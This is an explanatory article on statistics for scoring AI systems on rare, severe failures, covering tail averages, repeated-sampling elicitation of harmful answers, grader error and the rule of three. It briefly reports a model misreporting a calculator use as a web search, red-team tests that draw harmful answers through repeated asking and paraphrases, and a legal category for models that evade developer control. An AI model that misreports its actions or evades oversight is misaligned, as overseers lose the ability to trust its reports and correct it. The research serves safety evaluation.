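# Scoring AI systems on rare severe failures rather than average performance

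## Averages, tails and the two things that can be scored

Evaluators test an AI system by giving it a set of questions or tasks, scoring its responses and reporting a number, usually an average such as the share of questions it answered correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refused. An average is a good measure of everyday performance but a poor guide to failures that are both rare and serious. A chat assistant that gives working instructions for a poison to one user in several million has almost the same average as an assistant that never does.

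Statisticians, meteorologists, insurers and engineers have long had methods for quantities whose rare extremes matter more than their typical values. Most work adapting these methods to language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, dates from 2024 or later. Researchers have tried some of the methods on real models but have only proposed using others.

### What a benchmark average is an average of

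Suppose a company tests its chat assistant on a science benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the assistant answers 83% of the questions correctly. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about a longer publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two readings of such a figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of questions that these resemble. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the evaluators could have picked other questions. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore be unclear across the wider population.

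For safety, an assistant's results on 300 particular prompts usually matter only as evidence of how it will handle the wider population of prompts. The *input distribution* is the population of prompts or situations over which someone defines a probability. For the chat assistant, it could be every message that users send in a month, or only the messages from people trying to extract something harmful. The same assistant will have very different failure rates on the two, so a failure rate is close to meaningless without a stated input distribution.

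This matters because safety testers rarely sample ordinary traffic. Pre-release tests across the industry generally use prompts chosen for being difficult, high-severity or adversarial, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI. Such prompts show how a model behaves under stress, but a 2% failure rate on them does not imply that 2% of real conversations will go wrong, or even that a model that fails less often on the test will fail less often in use.

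### Severity, thresholds and the tail

A right-or-wrong mark also treats all failures alike. If the chat assistant insults one user and helps another to steal bank details, a tally of unsafe answers counts each as one. A *severity score* is a number given to a single output or episode, with higher numbers meaning more harm. The *grader* assigns this score or decides whether an output counts as a failure. It can be a person, a classifier or, very often now, another language model.

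*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scoring method. A language model trained for the purpose grades answers to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An answer counts as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. That cut-off is the *threshold*, the severity at which an outcome starts to count as severe. The *exceedance probability* is the probability that an answer's severity meets or exceeds the threshold. The *tail* is the part of the distribution that holds its rare, extreme values, here the few answers with the highest severity scores.

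Two assistants can have the same mean severity but different exceedance probabilities, which is a reason to measure both. In an invented example, two assistants each give 1,000 answers. Ten of the first assistant's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while forty of the second's score 0.25 and the rest score 0. Both have a mean severity of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.75, the estimated exceedance probability is 1% for the first assistant and zero for the second, although 1,000 answers are too few to rule out rarer failures.

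### Rare questions and rare answers

A language model produces text piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A failure can therefore be rare for two separate reasons.

A failure may be rare because the question is rare. For example, an assistant might go wrong almost every time someone asks about a certain chemical in a certain dialect, but hardly anyone does. Or the assistant may handle an ordinary question properly 9,999 times in 10,000 and give a harmful answer once.

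*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, defines a quantity that distinguishes these two. The *elicitation probability* of a query x, written p(x), is the probability that a sampled answer to x shows the unwanted behaviour. The failure probability for the whole service is the average of p(x) over the input distribution.

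Very different assistants can share that average. Suppose one assistant has p(x) = 1 for one query in every million and p(x) = 0 for the rest, while another has p(x) equal to one in a million for every query. Both fail on average once per million queries. If a tester takes 1,000 random queries and asks each one 1,000 times, the tester can expect about one failure from the assistant with uniform risk. With the other assistant, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has only about a 0.1% chance of picking a bad query and seeing any failure. The practical danger differs too. A malicious user who discovers a bad query can use it at will and pass it on. On the assistant with uniform risk, every query is equally likely to fail, so an attacker can only keep asking until a failure occurs.

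Testing only one answer per request misses many requests that a model will answer harmfully if asked often enough. Angell and colleagues put their 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). First they took one "greedy" answer per request, for which the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but clearly worse after thousands. The 74.0% is a share of requests, not of answers, and most individual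 answers may still have been refusals.

The wording of the question matters about as much. The same researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to make them adversarial. They estimated the elicitation probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 at just under one in a million for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and at 0.19 for the worst of its 25 paraphrases. An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording tested, so a tester who has measured one phrasing knows rather little about how the model will respond when the public words the request differently.

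Results on ordinary capability benchmarks also vary in two ways, between questions and between repeated tries at the same question. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, the models were inconsistent from one try to the next, and more of the variation was within questions. An evaluator who collects only one answer per question can't directly tell these two kinds of variation apart.

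### The arithmetic of scale

If each query independently has the same small probability p of failure, then n queries produce np failures on average, and the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, about 99.9% of 1,000-query tests show no failures. Over a billion queries, the same assistant fails about 1,000 times.

Real tests and services do differ in size by this much. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models handle billions a day. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. That August, Samaa TV reported that OpenAI's own count was above three billion, when the company expected 700 million weekly users. The number of users has since passed one billion,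 according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so the daily volume is probably higher now, though that publication gives no message total.

Taking the older and lower figure, and treating each message as an independent draw from one input distribution, the numbers run as follows.

| Failure probability per query | Chance that a 1,000-query test shows none | Chance that a 1,000,000-query test shows none | Expected failures per day at 2.5 billion queries |
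|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | 2,500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | under 0.01% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% | 250 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 2.5 |

A bigger test can detect rarer behaviours, but only down to a certain frequency. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations using a new model, drawing on about 1.3 million of them. OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times daily.

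The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues take the case of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. This gives an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none. A footnote in their paper treats the two quantities as equal, which is roughly right only when both are small. Which quantity matters depends on the severity of the failure. A company would want to know the expected number of insults, but for instructions that could kill many people, where one success is already a disaster, it would want to know the chance of at least one.

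Real queries do not all carry the same risk, so Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in n queries, which they call the aggregate risk, in terms of the separate elicitation probabilities:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Many tiny terms can add up to a large risk even when no single query looks alarming. The formula also shows that a well-designed test can miss a failure because n is so much larger after release. Testers often worry, rightly, that users will behave differently from the test set, but this problem remains even when the test queries come from exactly the population that the assistant will meet. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during testing and succeeds around the millionth in public use.

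### Scoring behaviour and scoring forecasts

Severity scores, exceedance probabilities and failure counts all describe the assistant's behaviour, meaning how bad its outputs are and how often bad ones occur. We can also score a *forecast*, which is a probability that someone states in advance and later compares with what happened.

Williams and colleagues scored both GPT-5.4's behaviour and their own forecasts of it. They fixed predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how the model had behaved in public use. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. The measured rate describes the model's behaviour, which is mild by the standards of AI harms, while the gap, a factor of about 21, describes the error in the forecast.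 Neither score determines the other, because a developer can accurately predict that its assistant will do terrible things or badly mispredict the behaviour of a harmless one.

Behaviour can be measured with tail averages, which give the mean severity within a stated worst fraction of cases, and with extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and of values above high thresholds. Forecasts can be judged with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they truly believe, and with the checks that weather services run on their own warnings. Rarity makes both jobs harder. Someone measuring behaviour may have no failures to measure, and someone judging forecasts can't tell whether one in a million or one in ten million was the better forecast after a thousand queries without a failure.

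An AI system can be the subject of a forecast, as GPT-5.4 was, or it can make forecasts itself. One model might predict tomorrow's wind speeds, while a monitoring model might read a conversation and estimate the probability that it will end in harm. The forecast is the output of these systems, so scoring it is a way of scoring their behaviour. This doesn't work for most of a chat assistant's answers, which state no probability that anyone could check later. A single study can also use both kinds of scoring. Jones and colleagues first measured behaviour, in the form of elicitation probabilities on a small set of queries. They then extrapolated to a much larger set and scored that forecast by checking it against the larger set.

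Other professions met these problems earlier because their work centres on rare extremes. A weather service exists in large part to warn of rare storms, and it learns within days whether each warning was right. An insurer can set premiums from the average claim and still go bankrupt on a few enormous ones. Engineers have to choose the height of a sea wall for a flood larger than any on record. AI evaluators have begun to borrow from these fields. In comments on draft NIST guidance, a group at Princeton called accuracy necessary but insufficient, and drew on a study of 14 leading models that used twelve reliability metrics taken from safety-critical engineering. But AI evaluators lack the natural units that the older fields have. Floods are measured in metres and insurance claims in money, while a grader has to supply a unit for the harm in a chat assistant's answer.

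## What an average hides and which summary numbers show it

Suppose a grader uses such a unit to score every output of two hypothetical models. Model A gives an output of severity 1, perhaps a mild insult, 10% of the time. Model B does so only 9% of the time, but one in 10,000 of its outputs has severity 100. All other outputs from both models are harmless and have severity 0. The mean severity is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 for Model A and 0.09 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.1 for Model B, so an evaluator who reports only the mean will call the two models equally safe.

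Some other summary numbers separate the models, some don't, and one makes Model B look safer.

| Summary number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 1.0 | 1.99 |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Probability of severity 1 or more | 10% | 9.01% |
| Probability of severity 50 or more | 0 | 0.01% |
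| Worst possible output | 1 | 100 |

### Quantiles and tail averages

A *quantile* is the severity that a given share of outputs do not exceed. The 99th percentile is 1 for both models because at least 99% of their outputs score 1 or less. Banks have long used the same statistic for financial losses, calling it value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that it gives only the smallest loss among the worst cases, however large the others are. Model B's 99th percentile would still be 1 if its rare outputs had a severity of a million instead of 100. A higher quantile does not help much, since Model B's stays at 1 up to the 99.99th percentile and then jumps to 100. An evaluator would have to know beforehand how rare the severe outputs are to choose a quantile that catches them.

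The *tail average* is the mean severity within a stated worst fraction of outputs. It is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), tail value at risk (TVaR) or expected shortfall. In the worst 0.1% of Model B's outputs, a tenth have severity 100 and the rest have severity 1, so the tail average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the mean, the quantile and the tail average as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, a single quantile has all the weight at one level, and the tail average spreads the weight evenly over all quantiles above a chosen level.

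Whether the tail average shows the difference between the models depends on the fraction of outputs it covers. The worst 10% already includes every harmful output from either model, so the tail average at that level is the mean divided by 0.1, and two models with the same mean get the same score. Real data can come close to this. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of a small Qwen model's replies to 2,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.0027 and the average over the worst tenth was 0.0206, so the worst tenth supplied about three-quarters of the mean. When Zhou added noise to the model's inputs, the two numbers rose and fell together. An evaluator worried about failures that happen once in 10,000 outputs needs to average over a fraction not much wider than the worst 0.01%, and needs enough outputs to fill it.

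Graders who use only a few severity levels create a trap in the calculation. Many outputs then tie at the quantile, and the obvious shortcut of averaging everything at or above it takes in far too many. For Model B's worst 0.1%, the quantile is 1, but 9.01% of outputs score 1 or more, and their average is only 1.11. The correct formula removes the surplus. For severity S, worst fraction α and quantile q, it is

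tail average = [E(S × 1{S ≥ q}) − q × (P(S ≥ q) − α)] / α

where E(S × 1{S ≥ q}) is the mean severity when every output below q counts as zero. For Model B this gives (0.1 − 1 × (0.0901 − 0.001)) / 0.001 = 10.9. With a sample of outputs, it is enough to sort them and average exactly the worst fraction, ties or no ties. Several definitions of the tail average agree when severity varies continuously, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out, and come apart when it moves in steps.

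The quantile of a combined risk can also exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose a company runs two assistants, each with a 0.8% chance per day of an incident of severity 100 and no other incidents. The 99th percentile of daily severity is 0 for each assistant. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1.6% per day, so the company's 99th percentile is 100. The tail average of a total, by contrast, is never more than the sum of the separate tail averages, which was Acerbi and Tasche's main reason for recommending it.

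### Exceedance probabilities, weighted losses and worst cases

An exceedance probability is easier to explain to a non-specialist than a tail average, and multiplying it by the number of queries gives the expected number of severe failures. It suits cases with a clear line between tolerable and intolerable, such as whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon. Its weakness is that it ignores how far above or below the threshold an output falls. In the example, Model B looks safer with a threshold of 1 (9.01% against 10%) but worse with a threshold of 50.

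Reporting the probability at several thresholds avoids relying on a single one, but fewer outputs exceed the higher thresholds, so there is less data to estimate from. A test of 10,000 outputs from Model B would yield, on average, one output above 50. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoided inventing a unit of severity for one of the behaviours it studied, runaway answers, by using the length of the answer.

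The *severity-weighted expected loss* multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the harm it does and adds up the results. If the severity scores already measure harm, this is the same as the mean, and Models A and B tie again. It differs from the mean only when someone reweights the scores. For example, if an output of severity 100 really does 1,000 units of harm, Model B's expected loss rises to 0.19 and Model A's stays at 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which a reader can't recover from the total alone. This measure works best where failures have known costs, such as mistaken refunds.

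The *worst observed case* is the highest severity found in a test. One bad output proves that a failure is possible and gives developers something to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. As testing continues, the worst observed case can only stay the same or become more severe. A test of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of finding one of Model B's severe outputs, while a test of 100,000 is almost certain to find one. Comparing two models by their worst cases is therefore unfair unless both were tested on the same number of outputs.

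### How much the numbers jump about

A number that shows rare failures has to depend on a few outputs, so it is noisy. Suppose an evaluator samples 10,000 outputs from Model B, of which 9% have severity 1. The worst 0.1% is ten outputs, and the result depends on how many severe ones the sample happens to include.

| Severe outputs in the test | Chance | Mean severity | Tail average, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
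| 0 | 37% | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.11 | 20.8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.12 or more | 30.7 or more |

In more than a third of such tests, the tail average is the same for Model B as for Model A. When it does show the problem, it may easily be off by a factor of two. The mean varies far less from test to test, but only because a catastrophe hardly moves it, and in a test that finds no severe outputs, Model B has the better mean. The 99th percentile would vary least, but it would be 1 in practically every test, so it wouldn't reveal the rare severe failures.

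When deciding whether pairs of models were equivalent, Zhou allowed their tail averages to differ by twice as much as their means, because a stricter rule would mostly have measured sampling error. This was necessary even for a broad tail, the worst tenth of outputs. Estimating the tail index, which describes how quickly a tail thins out, takes even more data.

### Tail numbers on real models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) made the early case for ranking language models by tail averages. They criticized the mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that measures how often a model beats its rivals but not how badly it loses. They took 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions and scored each answer on eight automatic metrics. They converted each score to its percentile among all the models' scores and combined the eight percentiles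 into one number per answer. They then compared the models' averages over their lowest-scoring answers, at every level from the worst few to all of them. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last on the other rankings they compared.

The method rests on a result from the theory of choice under risk. If one model is at least as good as another at every quantile, anyone who prefers better outcomes should choose it. If it is at least as good on the tail average at every level, which is a weaker condition, anyone risk-averse should choose it. Comparing quantiles doesn't settle the choice between the two invented models, because Model B has fewer outputs of severity 1 or more. But Model A's tail average is no higher than Model B's at any level, so a risk-averse buyer should pick Model A.

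The evidence that tail averages change real rankings is weaker than the Flan-T5 result suggests. A win count is cruder than mean severity, and Flan-T5 also ranked near the bottom when Nitsure and colleagues used quantiles. In their second test, five open models completed about 20,000 prompts ten times each, and a classifier scored the completions for toxicity. The quantile and tail-average rankings agreed with few exceptions. Converting scores to percentiles also discards magnitude, so an answer a hundred times worse than any other just ranks last. The method is useful for identifying models that give many poor answers, but Nitsure and colleagues did not test it on catastrophes.

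Chen and colleagues control the tail average rather than only measuring it. A model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, an automatic grader scores them, and the system may return any candidate that scores below a cut-off. If no candidate qualifies, the system declines to answer. To set the cut-off, people first rate the candidates for a sample of prompts. For each possible cut-off, the method takes the worst human rating among the candidates that would pass for each prompt, computes the tail average of those ratings, and adds a margin for sampling error. It then chooses the loosest cut-off at which this upper estimate, and the estimate at every stricter cut-off, stays within a target. The guarantee holds even if the automatic grader disagrees with the human raters, but the system then has to generate more candidates before one passes.

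Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, with 40 answers to each from Meta's Llama 2 7B. All three versions of the method kept the tail average within its target on prompts held back for testing. But a toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a copy of it retrained on skewed data stood in for the automatic grader. The guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the rated sample. For the version they favour, it is exact only as that sample grows without limit. The narrowest tail they controlled was the worst tenth, the level at which Models A and B are indistinguishable.

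Newer work on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, reports severity separately from success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study with twelve reliability metrics, tested 15 models on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. A language model checked each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authority. One metric is the share of tasks with no violation. Another is built from the average severity across tasks with a violation, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The newest models broke rules much less often, and most of their remaining violations were of low or moderate severity.

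Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise get a good average. Scoring safety separately helps, but the severity metric is still an average, and its scale is narrow. If Model A's insults count as low severity and Model B's disasters as high, a disaster counts as only four times as bad as an insult. Their combined safety score multiplies frequency by severity, which gives an expected loss of 0.025 for Model A and 0.0226 for Model B, so Model B is rated safer. The tests were also small. The customer-service benchmark has 26 usable tasks, which the researchers ran five times each, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in those 130 runs.

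### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A tester can also find the worst observed case for each query by asking it many times and recording whether any answer was harmful. Angell and colleagues report the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in their repeated-sampling experiment. The last column of the table is an added calculation, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Adjusted for possible grader error |
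|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 11% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0% |

The ranking changes only for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tie on greedy answers at about five requests each. The other three models keep their places. Some of the rise may come from switching to random sampling rather than from the number of tries.

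Grader error is a more serious worry. Even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000). That is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could look just as bad.

Angell and colleagues did not correct for this, although they list mistakes by language-model graders as a limitation. Their main contribution is a way to estimate the same probabilities with less computation. They use importance sampling, which samples from an altered model that fails more often and then reweights the results. They checked these estimates against the 10,000-sample results, but the same grader scored both, so the comparison could not detect the grader's errors.

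Their results limit how large the error can be, at least if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every model. The grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 2 in 100,000, not 1 in 10,000. The last column of the table assumes this worst case and removes the requests that the grader would have flagged by mistake. Most of the flagged requests remain for the three weakest models, but more than half are removed for Phi-4. The error rate may well differ between models, though, because a grader is more likely to misread a refusal that rambles or discusses the topic first than one given in a short fixed sentence.

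One experiment suggests that repeated asking can get harmful answers from a model that refused at first, but that the measured success rate depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without changing the wording. On single answers, none of their three automatic graders had found a harmful response to any of the 50. After 100 tries, the share of requests counted as successes was 100% with a check for missing refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a larger language model given detailed instructions. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%.

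Testers also disagree about how many samples to take. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that much of the rise in observed failures comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, and concludes that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour that testers could practically observe. A moderate number may be enough to find weak spots, but it is less convincing for comparing models, since the order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B became clear only after 1,000 samples per request. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which testers sample every prompt a few times and then use their remaining samples on the prompts most likely to have undetected failures.

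Drawing more samples does not fix this statistic's main weakness, which is that it counts a request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as a request that produces 5,000. The second is far more dangerous when an ordinary user sends it. Reporting each request's elicitation probability preserves this difference.

### Where the mean is the better number

Tail measures can miss a change in how often mild harms occur. An invented Model C gives an output of severity 1 in 20% of cases and is otherwise harmless. It insults people twice as often as Model A, yet its 99th percentile (1), its average over the worst 10% (1.0) and its worst case (1) are the same as Model A's. The mean does show the difference, doubling from 0.1 to 0.2. With 400 outputs from each model, the expected gap between the means is four times its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, so a modest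 sample is enough to detect it. The mean is a suitable measure for frequent, small harms, such as rudeness or minor factual slips, and it uses all the data.

The mean is also the right number whenever harms add up. Over a million outputs, Models A and B each do 100,000 units of harm on average, Model A through 100,000 insults and Model B through 90,000 insults and 100 disasters. If one disaster is equivalent to 100 insults, neither model is preferable. Preferring Model A therefore requires an argument, for instance that nobody can reverse or compensate for a disaster, or that the grader's score of 100 understates it. Such arguments are easy to make about deaths but hard to make about wrong charges and refunds, the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in customer service. A company that can correct each of these for a known sum can budget by the mean cost per conversation.

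## Defining, grading and counting severe failures

A company can look up how much a wrong refund cost, but an evaluator has to decide how to score an answer that helps someone plan an attack, and how high a score counts as severe. It is best to decide before testing starts, because someone who sets the threshold after reading the outputs can put it just above the worst one and report no severe failures, perhaps without meaning to.

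### Choosing a scale and a threshold

Recording each failure as a yes/no event is simplest but treats all failures alike, while an ordered scale preserves some of the differences. In *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) gave six small open models 3,840 prompts written to draw out extremist content. They graded the responses from 0 to 4, where 0 is a refusal, 1 is ambiguous or suspicious content, 2 is sympathy for extremist views, 3 is propaganda that spreads or justifies violence, and 4 is help with recruitment or attacks. On a yes/no count, Google's Gemma produced extremist content for 97% of the prompts and a DeepSeek model for 83%. Many of these responses were at level 2 or 3. The researchers draw the limit of free expression between those two levels, though they concede that people will disagree about where it belongs. With a threshold of 3, the level 2 responses would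 no longer count as failures.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool released by Anthropic. A language model invents scenarios and plays the user, and a judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or going along with a user's delusions. A score of 7 or more counts as a case of the behaviour. The score measures how plainly the behaviour was present, not how much harm it would do, so a 9 for flattery and a 9 for sabotage are not equally dangerous.

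Ordered scales also limit which statistics an evaluator can use. Level 4 on the extremism scale is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Exceedance probabilities and quantiles need only the order of the levels, while a mean or a tail average also needs the distances between them. An evaluator who averages the levels therefore treats two sympathetic remarks as equal to one attack plan. Scores from an automatic classifier have the same problem, and they can also bunch together at the top of their range.

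Deaths and dollars have real units. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses both, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

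- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The numbers are political choices. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

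An evaluator can't apply this scale directly, because it is based on harm in the world, such as 50 deaths, and a grader sees only the text of a test transcript. Someone has to choose a proxy, such as whether an answer gives expert-level help with a weapon, and then estimate separately how often such an answer would lead to mass casualties. The proxy is also hard to grade, because the law excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The grader therefore has to know what a determined reader could find elsewhere.

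Because the casualty threshold applies to each incident separately, a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand incidents would never reach it. The law partly makes up for this by also requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include any loss of control over a model that causes even one death or injury.

A threshold means little without a record of everything else that affects the count, including the grader's instructions and the source of the prompts. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the tool's configuration with every result. In one experiment, they compared a model with and without an instruction to behave oddly. The average scores differed by about six points with most of the models that played the user, but by only one point when GPT-5 did.

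### When most alarms are false

Suppose an assistant gives a severe answer once in 100,000 outputs. An automatic grader flags 90% of the severe answers (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). The expected numbers for 10 million outputs are as follows.

| | Severe | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 |

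Only 90 of the 10,090 flagged outputs, or about 0.9%, are real failures. An evaluator who treats every flagged output as a failure will overstate the failure rate a hundredfold, even though the grader is right 99.9% of the time.

A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, works backwards from the flags. If p is the true failure rate, the share of outputs flagged is

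share flagged = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the share flagged is 0.100899%, and the formula returns 1 in 100,000, as it should.

The numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the grader's assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the evaluator believes the rate is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, the corrected estimate is about 12 in 100,000, twelve times the true rate. If it is really 0.09%, the estimate is about −10 in 100,000, which is impossible. The same errors would hardly matter for a common failure. With a true failure rate of 5%, the first error raises the estimate only to 5.01%.

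More data on the grader would help, but the evaluator would have to run it on about 50 million outputs already known to be harmless to bring the resulting standard error down to even half of the true failure rate. Random variation in the number of flags adds further error. Even if the false-positive rate were known exactly, the corrected estimate from 10 million outputs would have a standard error of 1.1 in 100,000, slightly larger than the true failure rate.

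Checks on real graders have been much smaller than this. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Agreement was closest at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for a threshold of 7, but 40 conversations are too few to detect a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. They also had judges score the same conversations five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's often varied. A consistent judge is easier to work with, but it may be repeating the same mistake.

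The practical remedy is two-stage review, in which the automatic grader only selects outputs and people then check them more carefully. Reviewers could read 10,090 flagged outputs, though it would be a large job, but they could not read 10 million. Suppose they confirm 95% of the real failures and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless outputs. They would then have about 86 real failures and 100 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed cases would still be wrong. A panel could then discuss those 186 cases one by one.

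This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. An output that the grader misjudged is probably confusing for reviewers too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping the versions will not fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

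Reviewing the flagged outputs also won't find the ten failures that the grader missed. These are among almost 10 million unflagged outputs, so a random check of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Evaluators can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches, but planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. They can also make the grader stricter and review the additional outputs it flags. A few behaviours can be scored without any judgement, though most serious harms cannot. For example, Eshra and colleagues scored repetitive answers with a formula based on the share of distinct word sequences, which a program can compute exactly.

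### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can look for the largest p at which a clean result would still happen at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so after n clean tests the upper bound p on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. A clean run of 1,000 tests bounds the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of runs of that length would be clean.

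The rule applies to graders too. If all 40 hand-labelled conversations had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 7%.

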